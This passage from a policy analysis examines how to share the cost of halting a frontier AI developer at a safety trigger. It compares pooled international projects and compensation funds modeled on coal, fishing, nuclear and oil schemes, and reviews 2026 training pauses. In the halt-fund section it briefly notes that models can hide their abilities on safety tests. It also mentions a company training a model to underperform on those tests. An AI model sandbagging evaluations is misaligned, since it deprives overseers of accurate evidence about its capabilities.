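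The Intelsat model comes closer to giving companies a place. Intelsat was an international organization, founded in 1964, that owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar argue that it fits AI better than CERN or the Manhattan Project does, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than for science or war. MacAskill offers a specific design, which he calls a work in progress, in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026, also published as *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*). A small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it. Votes would be proportional to equity, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the equity. MacAskill expects most of the benefit to come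 from the project's monopoly on developing AGI and from limits that keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The 52 percent would belong to the United States rather than to A, though A might get a contract to build the models, or its government might give it part of the American share.

### Plan A shares the research and keeps the companies

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, sets out Plan A, the group's recommendation for governments. Plan A would pool knowledge rather than ownership. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, the United States and China would audit each other's data centers and agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities, which both would raise at the same rate. Existing companies would keep training and selling models below the ceiling. Other countries would get data centers, access to the models and a share of the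 wealth, but little voting power.

The group's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* explains how the sharing would work. Companies would run approved models for customers in one kind of data center and do all their training and experiments in another. They would still own the research centers, but almost all the work done there, including code and algorithms, would become public. Model weights and much of the training data would stay secret. To guard against theft, the centers could send out only about one megabyte of data per second. Anyone could rent computing power inside and get the same access as the company's own researchers.

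The group says companies would then lose their main competitive advantage. It wants this because a company that has to publish a better algorithm has less reason to race to find one. It very roughly estimates that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under this arrangement. If A's three-month lead rested entirely on algorithms and B could immediately use that share of them, A's lead would shrink to about one month. A would keep its weights, chips and customers, and it could still profit from using a new method first.

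In effect, Plan A gives the leader a license to continue. When the ceiling stops developer A, it also stops developer B, and B can learn little more from A's safety case because most of A's work is already public. The transparency document predicts that leading companies would dislike this, but it doesn't propose paying them for their secrets. The AI Futures Project considers such openness less desirable if the United States adopts it alone, because American companies would then publish their methods and get nothing from China in return.

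### MIRI's draft agreement and companies' losses

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the danger of AI much smarter than people, would stop frontier development instead of pooling it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that many. Smaller runs, down to 10²², would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 advanced chips (about $500,000 worth) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, and the halt could last for decades.

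The paper acknowledges that all this would "impose costs on industry and financial markets" and give up the American lead. Its main text proposes no payment for those costs, so a company would presumably have to ask its own government for compensation. But the agreement treats A and B alike, since both have to stop on the same day and both can keep selling their existing models. A might have the best model on the market for years, because B couldn't legally train a better one. A's investors would still lose heavily if they had paid for future models.

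A pooled project could follow the halt. Scher and colleagues mention a cautious, globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. They don't specify the details, including whether today's leading developer would have any part in it.

| Design | Members | Owner of frontier work | Who decides | Existing companies | What the halted leader receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
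| Multinational AGI Consortium | States that sign | Member states | Member states | Narrow AI only | Nothing directly |
| CERN for AI | European states and partners | Member states | Member states | Carry on as rivals | Nothing |
| Intelsat for AGI | A few democracies at first | Members, with 52% for the US | Members, by equity | No frontier training outside the project | Possibly a contract or part of the US share |
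| Plan A | US and China, then others | Existing companies | US and China | Train under a shared ceiling | A license to continue |
| MIRI draft | US and China, then others | Nobody, during the halt | A council, at first the US and China | Keep selling existing models | No payment in the main text |

### How Intelsat divided its shares

Intelsat's 1964 interim agreement based members' shares on forecasts of their international telephone traffic. Comsat, the private company representing the United States, began with 61 percent, and the agreement kept its share above half no matter how many countries joined. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and based each member's share on its actual use of the satellites, measured by six months of charges. The minimum share was 0.05 percent.

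An Intelsat member that accounted for 10 percent of the system's use put up 10 percent of the capital and had about 10 percent of the votes on the board, where no member could cast more than 40 percent. When use changed, members whose shares had grown paid those whose shares had shrunk. Members valued the satellites mainly at what Intelsat had paid for them, less depreciation, so nobody had to guess what the system might earn.

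This was simple because the owners were also the customers. Intelsat paid the manufacturers that built its satellites, such as Hughes, under contracts and gave them no shares. An AI project that copied the formula would give the largest shares to the members that used the most AI, and A's lead would earn it no shares. To give A a share for what it brings, the project would have to price assets that Intelsat never had to. Searches found no published proposal for doing this, so the method here extends the Intelsat model by analogy. The project would have to value at least four things.

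1. Chips. They have a market price, but a ban on outside frontier training would lower it by removing most of the other buyers for very large clusters. Cost less depreciation, as at Intelsat, would avoid this.
2. Model weights. The cost of training a model soon overstates its value. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so a model that cost $3 billion to train a year ago might cost $1 billion to reproduce today. The model that set off the trigger is especially hard to price, because A can't sell it before satisfying the auditors, yet it may be the project's best starting point.
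3. Trade secrets. A buyer who has seen a secret no longer needs to buy it. An independent valuer could examine it in confidence, or the project could pay later if it used the method. If A and B both know a method that saves the project $6 billion, crediting each of them with $6 billion would count it twice. Splitting the credit would give them $3 billion each.
4. Staff. Researchers can quit, so A can't contribute them as it contributes chips. The project could instead give researchers shares that they earn over several years of work there.

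### Valuing the leader before or after the halt

Even a good valuation can be out of date within weeks. In this example, which uses invented numbers, governments contribute $100 billion in cash while A and B contribute their frontier businesses. A reaches the trigger on January 1 under a leader-only halt, and B catches up on April 1. The last column shows the value of A's share if the project were later worth $500 billion.

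| Valuation | A | B | Governments | A's share | Later worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1, before the halt | $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 50.0% | $250 billion |
| February 1, during the halt | $140 billion | $120 billion | $100 billion | 38.9% | $194 billion |
| April 1, when B catches up | $120 billion | $120 billion | $100 billion | 35.3% | $176 billion |
| December 1, less A's safety costs | $170 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 45.9% | $230 billion |

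Moving the date from December to April costs A about $74 billion, which goes to B and the governments, so they have a reason to drag out the negotiations once A has stopped. Before the halt, A has a reason to hurry. It sees its own test results first and could join the project while the other members still expect its models to pass.

The fairest value depends on why A's price fell. In the last row, $30 billion of the $80 billion fall is what A must spend to make its model safe, which it would have had to spend even without rivals. The other $50 billion is the business and lead that A lost because B kept training. Deducting only the cost of the safety work from A's value gives A 45.9 percent. A and B would argue for a long time over how to divide the fall between these two causes. They would do better to agree on a formula before anyone knows which of them will stop first, such as each company's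 average value over the previous year, minus the cost of any remaining safety work.

The sale of BAE Systems' stake in Airbus shows how timing can affect the price a departing partner receives. In the spring of 2006, the British company was planning to sell its 20 percent stake to the majority owner, and the press valued it at about €3.5 billion. Airbus announced delays to its A380 airliner in June. In July, the bank appointed to set the price valued the stake at €2.75 billion.

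A could instead take part of its payment as cash, a license to sell the project's models, or a board seat. Cash would protect A if the project never got past its own trigger, but taxpayers would have to pay. A license would let A keep its customers. A board seat would give A a say in the restart, but also a conflict of interest, because A's director would profit from voting to resume.

### Concentrated power

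The main objection to pooling is that a single project might become too powerful. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, favors building the ability to slow AI development and still counts this among his chief concerns. He worries less about domestic regulation. An AI regulator could approve safety cases without owning a model, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Companies would stay separate and keep their secrets from each other. Rival countries have no neutral regulator that they all trust, so an international scheme is more likely to give one body the power both to approve AI and to build it.

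Supporters of international controls reply that ordinary AI development concentrates power too. Scher and colleagues think one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligent AI on the present path. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, setting an expiry date and requiring transparency. Plan A avoids a single project. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of its four principles is that several companies in several countries should reach similar capabilities.

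These replies are more persuasive when the alternative to pooling is an unregulated race than when it is Carlsmith's domestic regulator. If a government only wants to treat a halted leader fairly, it can share the cost through a levy or a fund and leave the companies independent. Merging them would be an extreme way to settle a claim for compensation. Pooling makes more sense where governments already want it for safety, with fairness to A as an added benefit.

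### Slow decisions

Dozens of member states might argue for months while a developer outside the project catches up. Scher and colleagues would limit this risk by starting with a council of two, the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. In MacAskill's design, the United States could win any simple majority vote alone. Decisions would be quick, but the other owners, including A if it held shares, would depend heavily on the United States.

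The members could also let safety staff halt a training run at once but require a board vote to resume it. A slow restart would still cost money, but the owners would bear the cost in proportion to their shares.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A offers no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying computing power. In its example, taken from the scenario itself, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job, and governments disagree over whether the rules prohibit it. An arbitration panel could settle some of these disputes if both countries accepted its rulings.

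### Stolen secrets and mistrust between the United States and China

One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to stop the technology from spreading out of a multilateral project, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable. Carlsmith expects the same difficulty even with a body that only reviews safety cases, because American officials would assume that secrets leaked immediately if some of its staff came from China or might secretly work for China.

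Leaked algorithms can undo a halt. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause, though AI that does its own research could speed it up again.

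The AI Futures Project estimates that the leak would fall from 67 percent to about 14 percent if researchers and auditors lived on the site and couldn't communicate with anyone outside. But outside scientists could then no longer check the safety cases. The group prefers to let most algorithms out and concentrate on protecting the weights. If A held shares in a project that leaked, the shares would lose value as outsiders caught up, which is another reason for A to prefer cash.

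Mistrust could keep the two countries from agreeing. Carlsmith answers that a race toward superintelligence may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country sees a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does and 10 percent if neither rushes. It should rush if it expects its rival to rush, but if it expects its rival to hold back, it may well do better to hold back too, because rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk. Each side then mainly needs good evidence of what the other is doing. Plan A would provide that evidence by tracking chips, and it estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of them.

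Astral Codex Ten points out that an enforced tie would suit China, which is currently behind. The United States would be giving up more, and much of what it gave up would belong to A and other American companies. Carlsmith expects the leading country to find it very hard to give up its algorithmic lead, especially since the other side would keep the secrets if the deal collapsed. Regardless of trade secret law, A's moral claim to payment is stronger here than under an ordinary trigger. The public may owe A nothing for stopping it from creating a danger, but a government that gives away A's methods to secure a treaty is using A's work for everyone's benefit.

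## Compensation funds in other regulated industries

A compensation fund shares the cost of a halt while keeping the companies separate. A rule known in advance sets both how money comes in and how much goes to a company that has to stop for the public's benefit. Germany pays electricity companies to give up coal, and American fishing boat owners have spent two decades repaying the cost of buying out their competitors. American nuclear operators insure one another, and Ecuador once asked the rest of the world to pay it for leaving oil in the ground. A fund for halted AI developers could borrow parts of each scheme by analogy, though some parts fit badly.

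### Germany's payments for closing coal plants

In August 2020, Germany adopted a law to end coal-fired electricity by 2038 at the latest. The law treats lignite and hard coal differently. Lignite is a soft brown coal that isn't worth transporting far, so power stations burn it close to the mine. Hard coal can be shipped from as far away as Australia.

For lignite, the government negotiated with the operators. The law sets compensation of €4.35 billion for two of them, with €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), which examines the RWE payment under EU subsidy rules, gives Germany's two reasons for not holding an auction. A lignite station can't run without its mine, so the closures have to follow a plan for the whole mining area. The two companies also controlled 90 percent of Germany's lignite capacity, which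 left too few bidders for competition.

Germany had considered options that would have cost taxpayers less. A minimum price on carbon emissions would have put the cost on energy companies and industry, but officials couldn't predict which plants it would close or when. Ordering the plants to close without payment would have interfered more with the owners' property rights, an issue that had already reached the courts over the country's nuclear exit. The government therefore pays compensation from the federal budget. RWE receives ten annual instalments, €173 million for each year from 2020 to 2023 and €318 million for each year from 2024 to 2029.

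Germany settled on €2.6 billion for RWE more than two years before it had the calculation it now relies on to defend that sum. The Commission had doubted an earlier estimate, which assumed that the lignite plants would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years. In December 2022, Germany submitted a new estimate for nine of RWE's 16 units. A consultancy took the price at which each unit could have sold its electricity in advance, subtracted the cost of lignite, emission permits and running the plant, and counted the profit only up to the end of 2026. Discounted at 7.5 percent a year, the lost profit came to about €2.2 billion. The €2.6 billion, which was to be paid in instalments, was worth only €1.7 billion when discounted the same way, so Germany argued that it wasn't overpaying. Germany and RWE had meanwhile agreed to close three of RWE's newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 and to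 keep two others open 15 months longer, without changing the total.

RWE's competitors still thought the payment was too high. Eight local energy companies pointed out that 13 of the 16 units had started up before 1976 and must already have recovered their costs. The environmental group ClientEarth argued that German law doesn't protect profits that depend on a favorable rule staying in place. RWE replied that its losses exceeded the payment. Germany couldn't pay any of the money until the Commission approved it, which took almost three years. European Newsroom reported that LEAG waited about two years longer.

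LEAG's terms suit an uncertain future better. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* explains that the terms separate the fixed extra costs of closing early, including support for workers, from lost profits, which a formula will determine. According to World Energy, about €1.2 billion is for social costs and repurposing the mines. The other €550 million or so can change with the electricity market, carbon prices and the final closing date.

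For hard coal, the German government held seven auctions in which plant owners named the price at which they would stop burning it. *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020), from the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, lists 11 winning bids for 4,788 megawatts in the first auction. Each winner received the price it had bid. The average was €66,259 per megawatt, far below the legal maximum of €165,000, and the total was about €317 million. The regulator ranked bids by price relative to past emissions, so a dirtier plant could win with a higher bid.

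RWE's deal works out at roughly €295,000 per megawatt, more than four times as much. The comparison is rough because lignite plants are cheap to run, so their owners lose more profit by closing them, and the owners also have to restore the mines earlier than planned. Even so, some of the gap probably reflects RWE's bargaining power, since it had only one comparable competitor.

The auctions also lost their competition. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) shows that too few owners bid in that round, so even the most expensive bids won and the average rose to about €102,800 per megawatt. By the last round, owners offered only about 280 of the 542 megawatts the government wanted to close. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) reports that the regulator then ordered the oldest plant on its list, with a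 capacity of nearly 780 megawatts, to stop burning coal after 30 months without compensation. At that round's highest price, a plant of that size would have earned about €66 million. Every later closure of a hard coal plant will also be unpaid. The threat of unpaid closure seems to have worked, since 41 plants with about 10.7 gigawatts accepted compensation over the seven rounds and the regulator had to ban only three from burning coal.

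### Fishing boats that paid for their competitors to leave

In 2000 the US government declared the West Coast groundfish fishery an economic disaster. The fishery had too many boats, and in 2003 Congress authorized $46 million to buy out about a third of the fleet. Owners bid the price they would accept to leave the fishery permanently. The program bought 91 vessels and 239 fishing permits for $45,662,471, or about $500,000 per vessel, according to NOAA Fisheries' web page *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*.

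Taxpayers contributed $10 million. The government lent the other $35.7 million, and the boats that stayed had to repay it through a fee of up to 5 percent of the value of their catch. The Federal Register's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions* (2015) gives the terms as 30 years at 6.97 percent interest, which the industry accepted in a referendum in October 2003. This followed the beneficiary-pays principle, since the remaining boats paid most of the bill and had fewer competitors for the same fish.

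The government did not start collecting the fee until September 2005. In *Funds applied to reduce Pacific Coast groundfish buyback loan*, the Pacific Fishery Management Council, which helps manage the fishery, blames this delay for more than $4 million of extra interest. The groundfish trawlers' share of the debt started at $28.4 million, and interest on it came to almost $2 million a year. In March 2015, after nearly ten years of payments, they still owed about $26 million.

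Congress passed a law in 2014 to refinance the loan at a lower rate, but the government never carried it out. In 2020 it reduced the debt by $5.9 million instead. The smaller crab and shrimp fleets had repaid their shares by 2017. NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program Sub-loan Balances* (2023) shows that the trawlers still owed $9.8 million. The council thinks the loan probably drove some trawlers out of business.

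### How nuclear operators insure one another

A reactor that shuts down after an accident stops earning money while many of its costs continue. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by its members, insures against this loss. *Summary of NPPD Nuclear Liability, Property, and Accidental Outage Insurance* (Mukusha, 2021) describes the policy of a public utility in Nebraska. The policy pays nothing for the first 12 weeks, then $1.5 million a week for a year and $1.2 million a week for two more years, with a limit of $210 million for a nuclear event. The utility paid about $218,000 a year for this cover, roughly a thousandth of the limit.

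The policy covers outages caused by accidental property damage. The utility would apparently get nothing if a regulator shut down an undamaged reactor because its safety plans were inadequate, and an AI halt is more like that kind of shutdown.

The insurer's largest payout shows how much one member can cost the others. Insurance Day's *NEIL facing largest payout ever after Duke decides to retire Crystal River* reports that the insurer agreed to pay Duke Energy a total of $835 million over a reactor in Florida. That is about four times the outage limit in the Nebraska policy, so much of it presumably covered damage to the plant.

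Nuclear operators also share their liability to the public under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each site buys $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors split the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, in payments that the regulations in the eCFR call "deferred premium charges". The shared pool is therefore about $15 billion in promised payments that owners don't have to set aside.

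If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the site's own insurance would pay $500 million, and the other $4.5 billion would come to about $47 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the money would take about two years. This limit protects the owners but might make victims wait for compensation.

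No accident has yet used the shared layer. The most expensive accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. Critics call the overall limit on liability a subsidy, because the industry would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest.

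### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon. In return he asked other countries and private donors for $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. The plan was called Yasuní-ITT. The United Nations Development Programme managed its fund from 2010, and donors could get a refund if Ecuador drilled.

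Correa canceled the plan in August 2013, saying that only $13.3 million had arrived, or 0.37 percent of the target. Drilling produced its first oil in 2016. In 2023, Ecuadorians voted in a referendum to stop the drilling, without any such payment from abroad.

The main weakness was that contributions were voluntary. Every country would benefit from a stable climate and an intact forest whether or not it contributed, so each could leave others to pay. Donors also had to trust that future governments would keep the agreement for decades. An American AI company that stopped at a trigger would protect people in other countries too, but Ecuador's experience suggests that voluntary donations from those countries would raise very little.

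### Choosing the terms

| Scheme | Who stopped | Who paid | How the sum was set | When the money came in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German lignite | Two power companies | Taxpayers | Negotiation | In yearly instalments |
| German hard coal | 41 plants | Taxpayers | Auction | After each auction |
| Pacific groundfish | 91 boats | Mostly the remaining boats | Auction | Afterward, over decades |
| Nuclear outage cover | A damaged reactor | Insured operators | Fixed weekly payment | Before, as premiums |
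| Price-Anderson | Nobody, since it pays victims | Reactor owners | Actual damages, up to a limit | Before for the first layer, afterward for the second |
| Yasuní-ITT | Ecuador's oil project | Foreign donors | Half the expected revenue | Before, in theory |

Taxpayers financed the German closures because the whole country wanted lower emissions, while the fishing fleet repaid most of its own buyout because the remaining boats gained directly. An AI halt benefits both the public and the halted developer's rivals, but, as with the levy, the rivals have the stronger duty to pay. This suggests that the industry should fund ordinary claims, with public money in reserve if the trigger is set well below the point of danger or several companies stop at once.

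The fund also has to choose between covering costs and covering lost profits. A company can document what it spends on idle chips and staff, but its lost profit depends on what would have happened without the halt. Even for electricity, which traders buy and sell years ahead, estimates of lost profit can change quickly. The average German price rose from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022. AI developers have no such market, so a fund would do better to pay for standing costs and leave compensation for lost customers to something like the levy on followers described earlier.

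An auction wouldn't work once a model had crossed the trigger. Germany could compare bids because it didn't much care which coal plants closed first, but a trigger singles out one company, which could name any price it liked. RWE's payment suggests that negotiation has the same problem. A fixed formula avoids it, provided the companies agree to the formula before any of them knows who will stop first.

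Money collected in advance is available when the halt begins, and every member has paid its share, including the developer that later halts. Collecting afterward costs nothing if no halt happens, but by then a follower might have gone bankrupt, moved abroad or reached the trigger itself. A combination, as in nuclear liability, seems best. The fishing loan also shows that the fund should settle how it will collect money before it pays any out, because interest starts accruing immediately and rule-making can take years.

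### An AI halt fund, with invented numbers

This illustrative fund is modeled on parts of these schemes. It does not come from any published proposal for AI, and all the amounts are invented. Of its three member developers, A earns $60 billion a year from AI, B earns $36 billion and C earns $24 billion.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Contributors | Every frontier developer that the trigger binds pays 0.25% of its AI revenue each year |
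| Insured event | A regulator orders a halt after an outside auditor finds that a model has crossed the trigger |
| Waiting period | Four weeks |
| Weekly payment | Two-thirds of standing costs for 12 weeks, then 80% of that amount |
| Cap | 20 times the full weekly payment |
| Concealment | The company loses its cover and repays what it has received |

Membership would be compulsory, because a voluntary fund might raise too little money, as Ecuador's did. Small developers could be exempt, as reactors under 100 megawatts are from the nuclear industry's shared layer of insurance. The fund would have to pay only for delays the regulator ordered, or a company could collect money for a delay it had chosen for business reasons.

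The waiting period makes companies bear the cost of short halts and gives A a reason to hurry early on. A 12-week waiting period would be far too long, since some leads over a rival may be shorter than that. The weekly payment is based on A's standing costs, which are what it still pays for the chips, electricity and staff of the interrupted training run, minus whatever it earns by using them for something else. If those costs are $150 million a week, A receives $100 million a week for 12 weeks and $80 million a week after that.

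| Length of A's halt | A's standing costs | Payment to A | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $0.6 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| 8 weeks | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion | 33% |
| 16 weeks | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | 50% |
| 26 weeks | $3.9 billion | $2 billion | 51% |
| 40 weeks | $6 billion | $2 billion | 33% |

A reaches the cap after 26 weeks. It never recovers much more than half its costs, so it always has a reason to finish its safety case.

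A contributes $150 million a year, B $90 million and C $60 million. After three years, ignoring interest, the fund holds $900 million. If A then stops for 16 weeks, the fund owes it $1.2 billion and is $300 million short. B and C make up the difference in proportion to their revenue, so B pays $180 million and C $120 million. To keep a large claim from ruining a follower, no company has to pay more than 1 percent of a year's revenue in any year, a limit modeled on the yearly cap for reactors. The limit is $360 million for B and $240 million for C, so both can pay their full share at once.

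Company A would lose its cover if it hid a test result, trained the model to do badly on the tests, or kept training in secret after the order. It would then have to repay the $1.2 billion, stay halted and keep contributing. It would keep its cover if it made an honest mistake, such as using a test that missed an ability. The investigators would need good evidence of intent, because models can hide their abilities without the company's help.

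The US Department of Energy covers the liability of the contractors that run its nuclear sites. It punishes safety violations with fines, or with criminal penalties if they are knowing and willful, instead of canceling the cover. Canceling it could leave the victims of an accident unpaid. A halt fund pays the company itself, so withdrawing the money would hurt only the company, its staff and its creditors.

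As with the time credit, a body separate from the auditors should decide claims. Otherwise the auditors could save the fund money by accepting a weak safety case and ending the halt early.

### Where the comparison fails

The first difficulty is that AI developers may all stop together. Nuclear operators can insure one another because one reactor's breakdown usually leaves the rest running and earning, but a trigger is supposed to stop every developer that reaches the same level. Suppose B stops shortly after A, also for 16 weeks, and has standing costs of $90 million a week. Its claim is $720 million, which brings the total to $1.92 billion and leaves the fund $1.02 billion short. If C alone has to make up the difference, at no more than $240 million a year, it will take more than four years.

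A and B could start paying in again after they restart. If all three companies paid their yearly limits, the shortfall would disappear in about ten months. But most of that money would come from A and B, the companies the fund had compensated, so their compensation would in effect have been mostly a loan. A loan could still help a developer that was running out of cash, but shifting much of the cost to others would require public money or a wider group of contributors. AI chip makers and cloud companies might be candidates, since they profit from frontier training without having to stop at the trigger.

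The price of cover points to the same problem. The Nebraska utility could receive more than 900 times its yearly premium because long outages are rare. In the example, A could receive only about 13 times its yearly contribution. The ratio could be higher if halts were very rare, but a trigger that worked as its supporters intend might stop a developer every few years, in which case regular contributions would be closer to saving than to insurance.

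The coal and fishing payments also bought permanent closures. An owner who sold a boat's permits couldn't use the money to return the next season and compete against the boats that had paid it. But A would return to compete against B and C after their payments had kept it in business. Because they would be supporting a stronger rival until it could restart, B and C are less likely to vote for the scheme than the fishing fleet was. As with an exchange of shares, the companies would have to agree before anyone's test results began to look worrying.

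Permanent closure also made the amount of compensation easier to settle. A coal plant had a known capacity, a record of its costs and a market for its electricity, though the parties still argued about RWE's payment for years. Losses from an AI halt would be harder to value, because nobody knows how long the halt will last and A's largest loss may be its lead, which has no market price.

A fund that pays standing costs avoids that argument because its payments don't depend on the lead. For a 16-week halt, it pays A $1.2 billion whether A keeps its whole lead or falls behind a foreign rival that never had to stop.

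## What the first halted developer loses

The best evidence on what a halt costs comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary pauses in 2026. Each company picked its own dates, stopped only part of its work and could resume when it was satisfied. A compulsory halt could easily cost more per week, because the developer couldn't choose when it started or tell customers when it would end.

### Anthropic's delays

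Anthropic has held back several model releases and delayed a training run. Tech Trenches reports that the company is still withholding some newer models from general release until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. Anthropic also held back an earlier model, Mythos, for four months starting in February. The clearest statement of what a delay lost is Amodei's estimate, in an October X post quoted by Tech Trenches, that this one had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. In his November essay, he claims more broadly that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

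These are a chief executive's own estimates of his company's sacrifice, and he has an interest in making it sound large. The revenue figures show no obvious damage. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 145 percent from the first quarter to the second, though the company held Mythos back for most of that time. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on general sale, but customers still bought much more of Anthropic's other models during the wait.

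Amodei announced the delayed training run on November 30. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story on WSOC-TV, says Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safety progress is unsatisfactory by then. Lotz adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

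Investors already knew about the training delay because Anthropic had disclosed it on October 26 in its S-1, the prospectus an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that the company described a delay of more than a month and warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Companies list almost any possible problem in a prospectus, so the warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the loss possible, but it doesn't indicate its size.

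The commercial cost of this delay probably hasn't appeared yet. A model due to start pretraining in November would not have been on sale by early December anyway, and Anthropic released two other models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9.

### The share price on November 30

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, up 15.9 percent from $91.88. News of the delay was already five weeks old, and several other things were pushing the price up, so the rise alone doesn't show that investors liked the delay or thought it cost nothing.

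The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. Other AI shares were also recovering. Benzinga's *Anthropic Rallies 12%, Alphabet Jumps 6% as AI Rebound Rolls On* (2026) reported that shares in Google's parent company rose 6 percent during the same session. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated summary, lists the index purchases and an analyst's revenue forecast as good news for the shares and the training delay as bad news.

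The shares were also very volatile. They had fallen 26.5 percent in their first four days of trading, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* describes a six-session rally from a low of $73.85 on November 25 to a record of $122.18 on December 3. If investors had thought the delay would cost Anthropic $15 billion, about 1 percent of its $1.5 trillion valuation at the share sale, nobody could have distinguished the resulting fall from the week's other price movements.

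### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped more of its work than Anthropic did, but less information is available about the financial effect. In August it suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. 80,000 Hours calls this an expensive decision but gives no figure. The Astra model still began to reach customers in early September, so the August pauses seem to have delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than months.

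In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Searches turned up no resumption date, so the length of this second pause is unclear. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra to September 28, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

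Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, just before OpenAI shelved its own next model. About a month later, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI released version 6.2, and so expected Anthropic's sales growth to recover. Google's new model, Argon, was still being evaluated. Anthropic must have nearly finished Opus 5.5 before OpenAI's September pause, so OpenAI would have faced this competitor anyway. The pause may have kept OpenAI from responding promptly.

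Nobody can yet compare the two companies' losses in money, because OpenAI has put off its own share listing until 2027 and hasn't had to publish a prospectus.

### How long a lead lasts

A six-month halt is long compared with the time companies have recently spent in first place. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single index of AI capability. It found that first place on the index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

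Seven weeks measures how often companies overtake each other, not exactly how long a lead lasts. A new model can take first place by a fraction of a point, and the company it displaces may be back in front a month later. Test scores for released models also miss anything a company has finished but not released, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A leader's technical advantage could therefore last longer than its time in first place. Amodei's statement that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart allows for somewhat longer leads, though he gives no calculation.

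The lead over Chinese developers is longer. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated that they were six to seven months behind the United States, or 13 to 14 months behind without the benefit of following American developers. The first figure rests mainly on Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often hold their best models back for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's writer would personally add about two months for this, which the headline range doesn't seem to include.

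The second figure is an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, based on computing power. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Capability has tended to rise by a similar amount each time computing power doubles. The institute estimates that the American advantage, which amounts to four doublings, should give a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling. It also estimates that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one, lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observed.

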